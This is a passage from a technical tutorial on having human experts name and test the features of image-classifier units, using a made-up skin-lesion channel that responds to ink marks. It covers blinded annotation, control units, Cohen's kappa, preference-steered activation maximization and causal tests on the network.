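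The answer form should include "no clear feature" and "several features". Otherwise, an expert who sees only blotches has to invent a name, and a polysemantic unit gets one name when it needs two or more. *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) included an "other" category for language-model features with no consistent pattern. Two graduate students who were not authors of the paper independently categorised 500 features and disagreed on 14% of them.

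In the *FaCT* (2025) survey, people rated 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 for how clearly each showed a single concept. The instructions gave examples of uninterpretable collections, which presumably made people more willing to give low ratings. Another example showed a pattern that is easy to see but hard to put into words. An expert may well see such patterns in skin images, so the form should distinguish "no clear feature" from "a clear pattern that I can't name".

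The engineer also records every image that an expert sets aside, with the reason. This guards against choosing the most legible image instead of the most representative one. If eight of ten images show brown blotches and two show purple strokes that resemble ink, a dermatologist will be tempted to base her reading on the strokes because she can name them. But nameable images often appear by chance. If a meaningless image has a 10% chance of resembling ink, at least one of ten such images will do so with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. "Ink in two of ten" is therefore a much weaker finding than "ink", and readers can't tell which one the expert's reading rests on without the record of rejected images.

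Choosing which units to study carries the same risk, since an engineer can quietly drop the ones whose images look bad. Colin and colleagues avoided this by fixing a set of 559 photographs in advance and taking the three features that contributed most to the model's prediction for each one. They excluded features active on more than 10% of image patches, but this rule did not depend on how the visualizations looked.

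Finally, the engineer mixes in control units without telling the experts which ones they are. Useful controls include:

- a channel from an untrained copy of the network, which should have no learned feature to name
- a channel whose feature she already knows from other tests
- a repeat of an earlier unit, to see whether an expert gives the same reading twice

Suppose a dermatologist names a clear feature for 24 of 30 trained units (80%), but also for 5 of 10 untrained units. The second result makes the first weaker evidence that the trained units learned those features. Ideally, neither the expert nor the person presenting the images should know which units are controls, because a presenter can give hints unintentionally.

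A control experiment by Colin and colleagues shows how misleading a result can be without this step. In an older task, participants saw the photographs that activated a unit most and least, then picked which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another. They apparently ruled out the wrong answer because it resembled the least activating photographs.

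### Naming regions of real photographs

In two studies, people judged regions of real photographs and chose their own names for what a network responds to. Neither study synthesised images, so there was no search that people's answers could guide.

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2019) worked with five annotators and a bird species classifier. For each of 12 species, they trained a small additional network that reproduced the classifier's score from five units instead of 4,096. For each photograph, they kept the smallest set of units that supplied at least 90% of the positive part of the score, and made a heatmap of the region each unit responded to. This produced 1,502 heatmaps from 691 photographs.

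An annotator saw all the heatmaps for a species together, not separated by unit, and sorted them into groups with names such as "eye" or "wing". She could move heatmaps between groups, merge groups, leave heatmaps unnamed or discard them as noise. The instructions ruled out groups of one or two images.

For most species, the annotators left about 20% to 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. Most photographs had at least one named region, but most annotators named every region in fewer than half of the photographs. The annotators largely agreed about which heatmaps to leave out. Most often all five named a heatmap, and next most often none did. Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the picture or vague background, which Hamidi-Haines and colleagues consider a possible warning sign about the classifier. Others were clear but too rare to form a group. Asking the annotators why they left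 a heatmap unnamed would have distinguished these two cases.

To measure agreement, the researchers compared the annotators in pairs. The Jaccard index, which is the number of heatmaps that both named divided by the number that at least one named, averaged 0.79. For the heatmaps that both had named, the researchers then matched one annotator's groups to the other's to maximize overlap. With one-to-one matching, 78% of these heatmaps fell into matching groups. When one group could match several, 91% did.

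These figures are encouraging but somewhat overstate the agreement. The 78% leaves out heatmaps that only one of the two annotators named. If we count those as disagreements, agreement falls to roughly 0.79 × 0.78, or 62%. The looser matching also accepts some odd pairs. In an example from a longer version of the paper by Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), one person's "eye" matches the other's "eye", "head" and "head and wing". None of the figures corrects for chance agreement. For the black-capped vireo, "eye" alone explained 88% of the photographs under one annotator's names, and two people who each put almost everything into one group will agree whatever the heatmaps show.

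In *Interpretable Network Visualizations*, Bianchi, De Santis and colleagues (2024) used a game to collect names on a larger scale. They took 50 photographs, five from each of ten classes, that a version of VGG-16 had classified correctly, and examined the network's last nine convolutional layers. In each layer, they grouped channels that responded to the same part of the photograph and dropped groups that contributed little to the prediction. This left 1,954 regions for 210 players, mostly computer engineering students, to label.

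A player saw only the highlighted region and had to guess the photograph's class from a random selection of classes. She could uncover more of the photograph up to five times, but lost points for doing so. After guessing, she typed the features that had helped her. Hiding the rest of the photograph is a form of blinding. Someone who sees a whole football pitch may write "soccer field" for a region that contains only grass. The game offered no list of labels; such a list might have suggested features that players would not otherwise have seen. It also included screening images to identify careless players.

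The researchers then merged the answers in several steps:

1. Remove the name of the guessed class from each label, so that "ear of the dog" becomes "ear".
2. Convert the labels to lists of numbers with Sentence-BERT, a language model that gives similar phrases similar numbers, and group the ones that lie close together.
3. Name each group after its most central word.
4. Score each label by how often players gave it, minus 0.1 for each hint they had used. A label that came only from players who guessed wrongly counts for a quarter.
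5. Merge regions in the same layer that share the same top label.

The merging made mistakes that a person would have caught. For a photograph of a church, "cross" and "crucifix" stayed separate. The game also led players to focus on whatever revealed the class. One region of the same photograph covered mainly sky, but its top labels included "steeple" and "cross". In the skin-lesion example, asking dermatologists to guess the diagnosis before describing the image would similarly draw their attention to signs of disease and away from ink.

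Bianchi and colleagues surveyed 165 people, 71% of whom had a background in AI, to evaluate the finished explanations. Respondents rated the explanations and three existing methods from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The labelled explanations scored 5.82 for informativeness, against 5.02 for Grad-CAM, a standard heatmap method and the best of the three. The two did not differ significantly on understandability, usefulness, trustworthiness or satisfaction. The survey measured whether people liked the explanations, which is weak evidence of whether the labels were right. The paper gives no figure for agreement between players.

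Some players didn't know the names of the things they saw, so Bianchi and colleagues recommend including experts. They also warn that relying too much on experts can make the network seem more specialised than it is. A dermatologist might write "atypical pigment network", a recognised sign of melanoma, for a channel that responds to any brown mesh.

### Measuring agreement

Free-form descriptions are hard to compare, so the engineer can turn one into a yes-or-no question. For example, if the first dermatologist wrote "ink marking", the engineer can show both dermatologists 100 synthesised images, ten for each of ten units, and ask whether each image shows an ink marking.

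| | Second says yes | Second says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First says yes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First says no | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 images, so the raw agreement is 0.70. But two people who answered at random would also agree sometimes. The first says yes to half of the images and the second to 60% of them. At those rates, chance would produce a shared yes for 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the images and a shared no for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which adds up to 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance agreement $p_e$, as a share of the most it could:

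$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.70 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.40$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.22 to 0.58. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because ten images of the same unit resemble one another and so aren't independent tests.

The same raw agreement can give quite different values of kappa. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators labelling sparse autoencoder features also agreed on 70.0%, but their kappa was 0.576. That implies a chance agreement of only about 0.29, which is possible because they had more than two labels to choose from. When a feature is rare, chance agreement is high, so kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high. If both dermatologists say yes to 2 of 100 images and no to 90, and each says yes to 4 that the other rejects, the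 raw agreement is 0.92 but kappa is only about 0.29.

The disagreements are often more useful than the statistic. Here, images where only the second dermatologist said yes were twice as common as images where only the first did. Perhaps the second counts any purple smudge as ink, in which case they should agree on a definition and judge a fresh set of images.

An engineer shouldn't accept an expert's reading of a feature just because the expert feels sure of it, since people can be confident in their descriptions without agreeing with each other. Colin and colleagues asked participants to describe features in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. They scored agreement by the similarity between descriptions, and plausibility by how well CLIP matched a description to the image regions that activated the feature. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a model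 trained without labels, at 3.68. Yet of the six models, DINOv2 had the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility, though the differences between models were fairly small.

How many experts to recruit depends on the question. In a pilot, Colin and colleagues found that they could estimate a whole model's interpretability more reliably by testing more units than by collecting more answers per unit. An engineer with one suspicious channel should instead spend her budget on more experts and more images for that channel.

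### When the experts agree and the unit detects something else

If the dermatologists settle on a definition of ink, judge another 100 images and agree on every one, kappa will be 1. But the calculation doesn't use the channel's activation, so perfect agreement shows only that the two experts see the same thing in the images.

Both dermatologists could be wrong about the channel for several reasons. A generator trained on the hospital's photographs may have learned to draw ink beside dark lesions, no matter which channel it is used to maximize. The channel may respond to anything purple, including bruises, or to the dark lesion that the ink surrounds. Dermatologists with similar training would probably make the same mistake in each case, so asking a third would not help much.

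In the 2018 version of the bird study, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues also checked how well the names corresponded to individual units. They assigned each unit its most common name and calculated the fraction of named heatmaps that carried their unit's name. The five annotators' averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.58. So people who largely agreed on how to group the regions still gave the same unit different names about half the time.

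Chiaburu and colleagues found a similar gap for single features. Most of their 16 participants identified the two features as "branches" and "water". But when participants predicted activations on other photographs, the average correlation with the true values was only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individual scores varied widely. A language model given captions of the image parts reached 0.66 and 0.88, so better predictions were possible. The study was small, but it suggests that people can name a feature reasonably without knowing when the unit will respond.

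One problem is that people usually interpret a unit, and check that interpretation, using the images that activate it most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, criticise earlier human studies for checking descriptions only against those images. They instead estimate how well a description fits the unit's activations across all inputs. For the skin-lesion channel, this could reveal a moderate response to hair that isn't apparent from the top images.

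## Correcting and steering the images with expert feedback

Suppose one of the dermatologists looks at the ten images of the suspicious channel and says that the purple strokes interest her, but the brown blotches get in the way. The engineer can record this feedback, and can also use it to change the search so that the next image has more strokes and fewer blotches.

In its general form, this adds one term to the objective:

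$$x^* = \arg\max_x \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) + \mu h(x) \,\big]$$

The steering term $h(x)$ is a score that rises as the image gets closer to what the person wants, and $\mu$ sets its weight. With $\mu = 0$ this is ordinary activation maximization. If $\mu$ is very large, the program draws what the person asked for and the unit has little effect on the image.

Some corrections leave $h$ out and change another part of the search. The table lists the main routes.

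| What the expert changes | Where it enters the search | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Starting image | the first image, $x_0$ | Published for feature visualization, but researchers or a program chose the image |
| Image prior | $R$, or the generator | Expert feedback is a possible construction; published for medical image synthesis |
| Region free to change | a mask inside $R$ | Published, with masks drawn by a program |
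| Facet of the unit | $h$, built from example photographs | Published, with themes chosen by the researchers |
| Text prompt | the generator's starting instructions | Published, with prompts chosen by a program |
| Choice among variants | selection by hand | Possible construction; published for drawing shoes, faces and art |
| Pairwise preferences | $h$, learned from choices | Possible construction; published for designing molecules |

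No expert in the feature visualization studies below looks at an image, gives a verdict and gets a new image back. The parts of such a loop exist, but mostly in other fields.

### Starting image, prior and mask

A new starting image can lead the search to a different peak without changing the objective. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies this to features inside a diffusion model, starting gradient ascent from an image generated with the feature's activation artificially increased. (In that paper, "steering" means this change in the network's activations, not a term like $h$.) An expert could supply the starting image instead, such as a photograph of skin with ink on it.

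Some of the starting image may survive, as the cats did in the "bow tie" image. For example, the unit $4x_1$ ignores the second pixel, so a search that starts at $(0, 5)$ with no penalty leaves that pixel at 5. A size penalty would shrink it to zero, but a learned prior that assigns high probability to images with ink would not. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a search from a real photograph easily produces an adversarial example. The dermatologist would then get back her own photograph, almost unchanged but with a high activation.

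Experts can also correct the prior by rejecting implausible images. In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) did this for a generator of bone marrow images, though they were not using it to explain a unit. A pathologist checked thousands of synthetic images against seven criteria, such as cell size and nucleus shape, and flagged any image that violated one. The researchers trained a second network to predict these verdicts and used its predictions to fine-tune the generator. The images improved on automatic measures and in the experts' evaluation.

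An engineer could use a generator like this for activation maximization, but using it to find faults would be risky. A dermatologist may reject synthetic lesions with ink on them because ink is not part of a lesion. A generator trained on her verdicts would stop drawing ink, and the search would then be unlikely to reveal a channel that detects it.

A mask restricts where the program may change the picture. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, start from a real photograph $\hat{x}$ and raise or lower a neuron's activation while penalising changes to the main object. In simplified form, the penalty is

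$$R(x) = \| S \odot (x - \hat{x}) \|^2$$

where $S$ is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies the two pixel by pixel. They applied it to a neuron that earlier work had labelled spurious for the class "fiddler crab". Raising the activation made the sandy background more prominent, and lowering it removed the sand, while the crab hardly changed.

A program found the object in those photographs, but a dermatologist could instead outline a lesion by hand, using a mask that keeps the lesion unchanged, and see how the search alters the skin around it. This is one of the safer corrections because she can compare the result with the original photograph and knows exactly which changes she ruled out. It can still mislead her if the channel responds to the lesion's border, which the mask also keeps unchanged.

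### Asking for one facet of a unit

The simplest published way to steer the image is to add another unit's activation to the objective. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier work that maximised "bird" together with either "apron" or "candles" and got two quite different pictures of birds. A person can request content this way if the network has a unit for it.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction by building the steering term from example photographs. They needed this for CLIP, whose neurons often respond to one subject in several forms. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic drawings of him, and to the written word "spider". An ordinary search may show only one of these forms or blend them into a nonsensical picture. Of 50 sampled neurons, they classed 76% as interpretable and a further 18% as polysemantic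 with interpretable facets.

Their method, faceted feature visualization, turns a person's choice of theme into a term in the objective:

1. Choose a theme, such as faces, and collect photographs of it. Goh and colleagues took faces from two face datasets, and architecture, indoor scenes and nature from a dataset of scenes.
2. Run these photographs and a set of generic ones through the lower layers of the network, and record the activations $g(x)$.
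3. Train a linear probe on the recordings. The probe is a list of weights $w$, one per activation, chosen so that the weighted sum $w^\top g(x)$ is high for the theme and low for generic photographs.
4. Search for the image that maximises

$$f(g(x)) + w^\top\big( g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x)) \big)$$

Here $f$ is the rest of the computation, from the lower layers up to the unit, so $f(g(x)) = a(x)$. The gradient $\nabla f$ lists how much the unit's activation would rise if each lower activation rose slightly. Multiplying each lower activation by its entry in the gradient roughly estimates how much it contributes to the unit. The probe then adds up the contributions that belong to the theme, so an image scores well if it activates the unit *through* the theme, such as faces.

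The more obvious term, $w^\top g(x)$, would reward faces whether or not the unit responds to them. Goh and colleagues report that their version produces far better visualizations. They believe the gradient acts as a filter, reducing the weight of lower activations that are irrelevant to the unit. If a lower activation detects letters but doesn't affect the unit, its entry in the gradient is zero, so it adds nothing to the term when letters appear in the image.

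The person steers the images by choosing the photographs that train the probe, and the comparison set matters as much as the theme. If the engineer trains the probe on photographs of ink on skin against generic photographs of dogs, streets and furniture, the probe could separate the two sets by recognising skin, and the "ink" images would show skin. She should compare marked skin with unmarked skin. She should also run themes other than the one she suspects, such as bruises and hair. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the work on CLIP, displays a fixed set of six themes beside the unrestricted images, which is fairer than generating images only for the theme one expects.

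The evidence that faceting works is mostly the images themselves and the researchers' own judgement of their quality. For each neuron in their main diagram, Goh and colleagues also chose whichever image, ordinary or faceted, illustrated it best. That is reasonable for an overview, but it means the match between an image and its label isn't independent evidence for the label.

### Choosing a prompt for a diffusion model

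Most experts find it easier to ask for what they want in text. DiG-IN uses Stable Diffusion, which generates an image from random noise and a text prompt. Augustin and colleagues run it with a sampler that adds no further randomness, so the same noise and prompt always give the same image. DiG-IN can then trace the gradient of a neuron's activation back through all the denoising steps. It adjusts the starting noise and each step's own copy of the numbers that encode the prompt until the image activates the neuron strongly.

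The search still needs an initial prompt, which a program chooses. A vision-language model lists the objects in the training photographs that activate the neuron most. Stable Diffusion draws several pictures of each object, and the search starts from the object whose pictures activate the neuron most on average. Augustin and colleagues present the lack of manual prompt tuning as an advantage, and *DEXTER* (2025) also searches for its prompts automatically. Letting a dermatologist type a prompt such as "purple pen marks on skin" would be a small change to the program, though neither paper does this.

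Adding pen marks to the prompt would change the evidence considerably, because Stable Diffusion tends to draw what the prompt requests, and the optimisation may alter the encoded prompt without removing the marks. In one DiG-IN experiment, Augustin and colleagues visualised four neurons that all respond to some kind of water, and found that the images made for each neuron did not strongly activate the other three. If the generator had just been adding generic water, the images should have activated all four. An engineer could similarly measure how strongly each steered image activates many channels and check whether the intended channel stands out.

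### Choosing among variants

Some people find it easier to pick an image than to say what they want. In interactive evolution, a program shows a set of variants, a person picks the ones she prefers, and the program breeds the next set from them. Bontrager, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Interactive Evolution*, did this with a generator that turns a code of 20 numbers into an image. The program showed 20 images each round. It kept the codes of the chosen images and mixed pairs of them, taking each number at random from one parent or the other. It then mutated about half of the kept and mixed codes, by an amount the user set with a slider, and added at least two new random codes.

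Sixteen volunteers tried to recreate a target picture of a shoe, and then a face, in at least ten rounds each. Many got close to the shoe within a few rounds, but with faces they usually matched only a few characteristics. Sometimes the best picture disappeared in a later round. Visual flaws also built up over the rounds, probably because mixing and mutation moved the codes outside the range the generator was trained on. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024) continues this work for art.

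To adapt the method to feature visualization, an engineer could compute the channel's activation for every variant and show the dermatologist only those above a threshold, such as 90% of the best unsteered activation. A generator of this kind produces a picture in one pass, so she would wait far less than with EnergyDPS. But ten rounds of 20 pictures add up to 200 for one channel, and Bontrager and colleagues describe user fatigue as a persistent problem even in simpler tasks.

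The volunteers' success is also the main reason for caution. They bred recognisable shoes with no unit in the loop, so selection alone can produce the picture a person has in mind. If a dermatologist suspects that a channel responds to ink and her selections produce an image of ink after ten rounds, we should expect roughly the same result from any channel, unless the minimum activation is set high enough to prevent it.

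### Learning a score from pairwise choices

Preference learning replaces some of this repeated choosing with a model of the person who chooses. The expert sees two images, $A$ and $B$, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, assumes that each image has a score and that the probability of picking $A$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(h(A) - h(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(h(A) - h(B))}}$$

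Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. A program then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a scoring network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by maximising

$$\sum_k \log \sigma\big(h_\theta(\text{winner}_k) - h_\theta(\text{loser}_k)\big)$$

*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) gives essentially the same objective for reward models, which learn from people's choices to score a language model's answers.

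Suppose the images have two pixels and the score is $h_\theta(x) = \theta x_2$. An expert compares 100 pairs whose second pixels differ by 1, and she picks the image with the brighter second pixel 88 times. The best fit has $\sigma(\theta) = 0.88$, so $\theta$ is about 2. If she had picked that image all 100 times, there would be no best fit, because a larger $\theta$ would always match her choices slightly better. The program would then need a penalty to keep $\theta$ finite. The strength of the steering therefore depends on the expert's consistency as well as on $\mu$.

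Only differences between scores are meaningful. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to both scores in a comparison leaves the probability unchanged. The constant doesn't affect a single search, because its gradient is zero. But if the expert only compares images of the same unit, each unit's scores can shift by a different constant, so the scores can't be used to tell which of two units has clearer images.

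The model also assumes that preferences are transitive, that one number captures them, and that annotators do not differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists these assumptions and notes that they often fail in practice. One dermatologist may favour sharp strokes and another realistic skin, and a score fitted to both could match neither's preferences. The choice of losing images also matters, because if they are all speckle, the score will penalise speckle and little else.

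The closest precedent with experts comes from chemistry, and it covers every step from collecting their choices to steering an optimisation with them. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, 35 chemists at Novartis compared molecules in pairs and supplied over 5,000 annotations across several rounds. A simple neural network learned a score from their choices, and the researchers used that score to bias the automated design of new molecules.

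The researchers wanted to reproduce the chemists' judgement, however, so a molecule that scores well has at least met that goal. A feature visualization is supposed to show what the unit responds to, and an expert can prefer an image that doesn't. It would probably help to ask her which image looks more like the photographs that activate the channel, instead of which is clearer. Nobody is likely to collect 5,000 choices for one channel, so the engineer would have to pool choices across channels, and the score would then mostly capture the expert's general taste in images.

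### How a reward changes the picture

The two-pixel example shows how this can go wrong even with a perfectly fitted score. The unit is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $\lambda = 1$ and the plain size penalty, and the unsteered image is $(3, 1)$. The expert's choices add a reward of $2x_2$, which corresponds to $h(x) = x_2$ with $\mu = 2$. The slope for the second pixel becomes $1 + 2 - x_2$, which is zero at $x_2 = 3$, so the steered image is $(3, 3)$. Anyone who saw it would wrongly conclude that the unit responds equally to both pixels.

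The rise in activation from 10 to 12 doesn't support this reading, because it comes from the steered image's larger norm, which is $\sqrt{18}$ (about 4.24), compared with $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.16) for the unsteered image. Scaled down to the same norm, the steered image is about $(2.24, 2.24)$ and its activation is 8.94, about 11% lower than that of the unsteered image.

The same reward can next be applied to a control unit, $3x_1 - x_2$, which the second pixel suppresses. Zero stands for mid-grey, so negative values are darker than grey. The unsteered image is $(3, -1)$, with the second pixel correctly dark. The reward changes the slope for that pixel to $-1 + 2 - x_2$, and the image becomes $(3, 1)$. The second pixel is now bright, as if it excited the unit. The unsteered search gives exactly the same image for $3x_1 + x_2$, so an expert could not tell from the image whether the pixel excites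 the unit or suppresses it.

The filter in faceted visualization would have prevented this mistake. For these units it amounts to multiplying the reward for the second pixel by the unit's own weight on that pixel:

| Unit | No steering | Plain reward | Filtered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x_1 + x_2$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 3)$ | $(3, 3)$ |
| $4x_1$ | $(4, 0)$ | $(4, 2)$ | $(4, 0)$ |
| $3x_1 - x_2$ | $(3, -1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, -3)$ |

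With the filter, the unit that ignores the second pixel keeps its image, and the suppressed unit gets a darker pixel instead of a brighter one. But the filter doesn't prevent exaggeration. The weights still look equal in the image for $3x_1 + x_2$, and the suppression in $3x_1 - x_2$ looks three times as strong as before. In a real network the gradient also changes as the image changes, so the filter probably protects less well than it does in this table.

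### Safeguards

The engineer should report the activation at equal image norm, since a larger norm alone can raise the raw value. With a real network, she has to rescale the steered image and run it through again, because the activation is rarely proportional to the norm. For images from a generator, matching brightness and contrast is a more natural comparison.

Even when the drop is small, however, an image can contain a lot that has nothing to do with the unit. Under the plain reward, the unit $4x_1$ goes from $(4, 0)$ to $(4, 2)$, and its activation at equal norm falls from 16 to 14.3. That is the same 11% loss as for $3x_1 + x_2$, although $4x_1$ ignores the second pixel. For any unit that is a weighted sum, adding irrelevant content half as strong as the original image lowers the activation at equal norm by 11%, and adding content a third as strong lowers it by only 5%.

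So she should also compare the steered image with one made without the steering term. The simplest way is to rerun the search from the same seed with $\mu = 0$ and show both images side by side. She can also continue from the steered image with the reward switched off. Starting from $(3, 3)$ with a step size of 0.5, the second pixel goes from 3 to 2, 1.5 and 1.25, and settles at 1. In a real network, ink that fades like this came from the reward. Ink that stays may mark a separate peak, which is what someone asking for a facet hopes to find. It may also have no effect on the channel and remain only because the prior allows it, so she should erase it and see whether the activation drops.

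Applying the same steering to control units shows how much of the picture the reward would have produced anyway. For a unit with weights $w$ and a reward of $\mu v^\top x$, where $v$ holds the rewarded weight of each pixel, the best image under the plain penalty is

$$x^* = w + \mu v$$

The added part, $\mu v$, doesn't depend on the unit. In the table above, the plain reward adds $(0, 2)$ to all three images, so the addition carries no information about any of them. In real networks the effect of steering is less uniform, and the informative part is whatever differs between units. Suppose the engineer applies the same ink steering to 20 other channels and mixes all the images together. If the dermatologists name ink in 8 of 10 images of the suspicious channel and in 7 of every 10 images of the other channels, the steering explains nearly all the ink they named in the suspicious channel's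 images. Different dermatologists should steer the images and name them.

The last safeguard is to test the interpretation on data that nobody steered. If we raise the second pixel by 1 and leave the first alone, the activations of the three units change by +1, 0 and −1, which is enough to distinguish them. For one CLIP neuron that responds to Donald Trump, Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images covering the range from strong inhibition to strong activation. According to the appendix of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the person who sorted such images into categories did not know how strongly each one activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images with the highest activations were related to Trump, a result that does not depend on any visualization of the neuron.

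An expert's feedback can also go into such tests from the start. In *ConceptViz* (2025), a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder features in language models, users can enter their own text to see how strongly a feature responds, then turn the feature up or down and watch the output change. This forms a loop because each result can prompt the next test, and users have no synthesised image to steer towards their expectations. For the skin-lesion channel, that might well be a better use of the dermatologists' time than asking for clearer strokes.

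### Correcting the model instead of the picture

Suppose the tests confirm that the channel detects ink, and the dermatologists object that ink should not affect a diagnosis. The engineer could steer the ink out of the pictures. In the two-pixel example, a reward of $-x_2$ changes the image from $(3, 1)$ to $(3, 0)$. She could also retrain the network until the unit becomes $3x_1$, whose unsteered image is also $(3, 0)$. Both corrections produce the same picture, but if she only steers the image, the network still responds to ink.

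In *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) let users correct a network they had trained to write captions for videos, whose neurons were linked to topics such as "dance" or "dog". When a caption missed something, a user supplied the missing topic. The program raised the activations of the linked neurons, then fine-tuned the part of the network that processes the video so that it would produce those higher activations on its own. For each of 20 videos with inaccurate captions, they corrected the network on the first half and tested it on the second. The captions improved for 17 of the videos, but the two halves of a video are so similar that this is weak evidence that the corrections would help with other videos.

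Feedback of this kind can also build a person's mistakes into the network. In *Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)*, Geissler, Krupp and colleagues (2025) had 14 participants drag points on a map of a model's internal representation between rounds of training. Performance improved, but the researchers warn that the model treats the user's input as ground truth, including any biases. Any such change to the network also makes the old visualizations out of date, so the engineer has to generate new ones, without steering, and check whether the response to ink has gone or has only moved to another channel.

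## Testing the expert's reading on the network

Suppose the two dermatologists agree that the suspicious channel fires on ink. Their agreement can't show whether this reading is correct, so the engineer has to derive predictions from it and compare them with what the network does. As before, the hospital, the channel and its numbers are made up.

### Turning a reading into a prediction

As it stands, "fires on ink" can survive almost any result. If the channel stays silent on an inked photograph, someone can say that the ink was too faint. So the engineer writes down four things before she looks at any activations:

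- the activation above which the channel counts as firing
- what counts as ink, with a dermatologist who can't see the activations labelling the photographs
- which photographs she will use, none of which anyone used to form the reading
- the results that would sink the reading

She decides that the channel must fire at least twice as often on photographs with ink as on photographs without it. Erasing the ink must also stop the channel from firing on at least half of the inked photographs that activate it.

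She can use four kinds of test, listed in this table from weakest to strongest. The later ones need more access to the network.

| Test | What "fires on ink" predicts | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | The channel fires more often where there is ink | The unit responds to ink, as a correlation |
| Edited or purpose-made images | Erasing ink silences the channel, and adding ink makes it fire | The unit responds to ink, as an effect |
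| Changing the activation | Switching the channel off lowers the malignancy score on inked photographs | The network uses the unit |
| Later layers | Ink affects the score through this channel | The network uses the unit as an ink detector |

None of them bears on the remaining claim, that the feature is proper evidence for the diagnosis. The dermatologists have to judge that.

### New photographs

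The channel fires on 80 of 100 held-out photographs with ink and 30 of 100 without it. The reading passes this test easily, and 73% of the firings (80 of 110) are on photographs with ink.

That 73% depends on what share of her test photographs had ink. If 10% of the hospital's photographs have ink, then in 1,000 of them the channel fires on 80 with ink and 270 without, so only 23% of its firings are on inked photographs. She should report the two firing rates, 80% with ink and 30% without, because they don't depend on that share.

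*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is the historical model for combining tests like these. It examined ten neurons that seem to detect curves, all in one layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. The researchers expected the work to take a week, but it took months. Feature visualizations of these neurons always showed curves, even with a diversity term.

To check this on photographs, Cammarata labelled over 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated neuron 379. He drew equal numbers of images from each band of activation and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, images with no curve, and "opposing" curves, which were more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. His labels matched the activations well, with clear curves at the top of the range and opposing curves at the bottom. The labels did not feed back into any search.

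But strong activations are very rare. The neuron fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weakly activating images had no curve that Cammarata could see. The researchers therefore weighted each activation level by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. For example, if a unit outputs 1 on 90 images and 30 on 10 others, the strong responses are 10% of its firings but 77% of its total output (300 of 390). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves supply 55% of neuron 379's output.

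That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata did not label as curves. Cammarata and colleagues attribute this to labelling errors and noisy images. When they visualised which inputs from the previous layer had activated the neuron, many of the unexplained images turned out to contain subtle curves. Cammarata had also found such curves hard to judge because hours of looking at curves gave him afterimages. The explanation is plausible, but a reading becomes hard to refute if the neuron's own activations can be used to overrule the person who labelled the test. A second labeller who knew nothing about the neuron would have been a better judge of the disputed images.

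### Edited and purpose-made images

The engineer erases the ink from the 80 inked photographs on which the channel fired. The channel stops firing on 24 and still fires on 56. Supporting the expert's reading required it to stop on at least 40, or 50%, so the correlation with ink doesn't explain what causes the channel to fire on most of these images. Chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall, since the 95% interval for the share that stopped is about 20% to 40%.

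Even the 24 need a control, because erasing anything changes the picture. If painting over an equal area of plain skin also silenced 20 of the 80, the 24 would provide almost no evidence about ink.

Erasure can also miss a real cause. If either ink or a dark lesion border is enough to make the channel fire, erasing the ink from a photograph with both leaves the border, and the channel keeps firing. So the engineer also paints ink onto the 70 ink-free photographs on which the channel had not fired. The channel now fires on 14 of them, so ink is sometimes enough on its own but usually isn't.

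Drawing images from scratch gives more control than editing photographs. Neuroscientists have long used drawn images in animal experiments, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* used 362 shapes from such experiments to test the units of an artificial network. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves of varying orientation and radius, and some of these drawings activated neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Colour made little difference. They also drew angles, which resemble curves, and the neurons responded more strongly as the corners became rounder. But barely visible changes in a drawing could shift the activation by several standard deviations, which one would not expect from the description "detects curves".

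A program can draw a curve from a formula, but not a scruffy pen mark on skin. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, have an image generator draw whatever the reading names:

1. Keep the neurons whose strongest activations are far above their typical ones.
2. Cluster the 20 images that activate each neuron most, and have CLIP choose two names per cluster from a fixed list.
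3. Generate images of each name with a text-to-image model.
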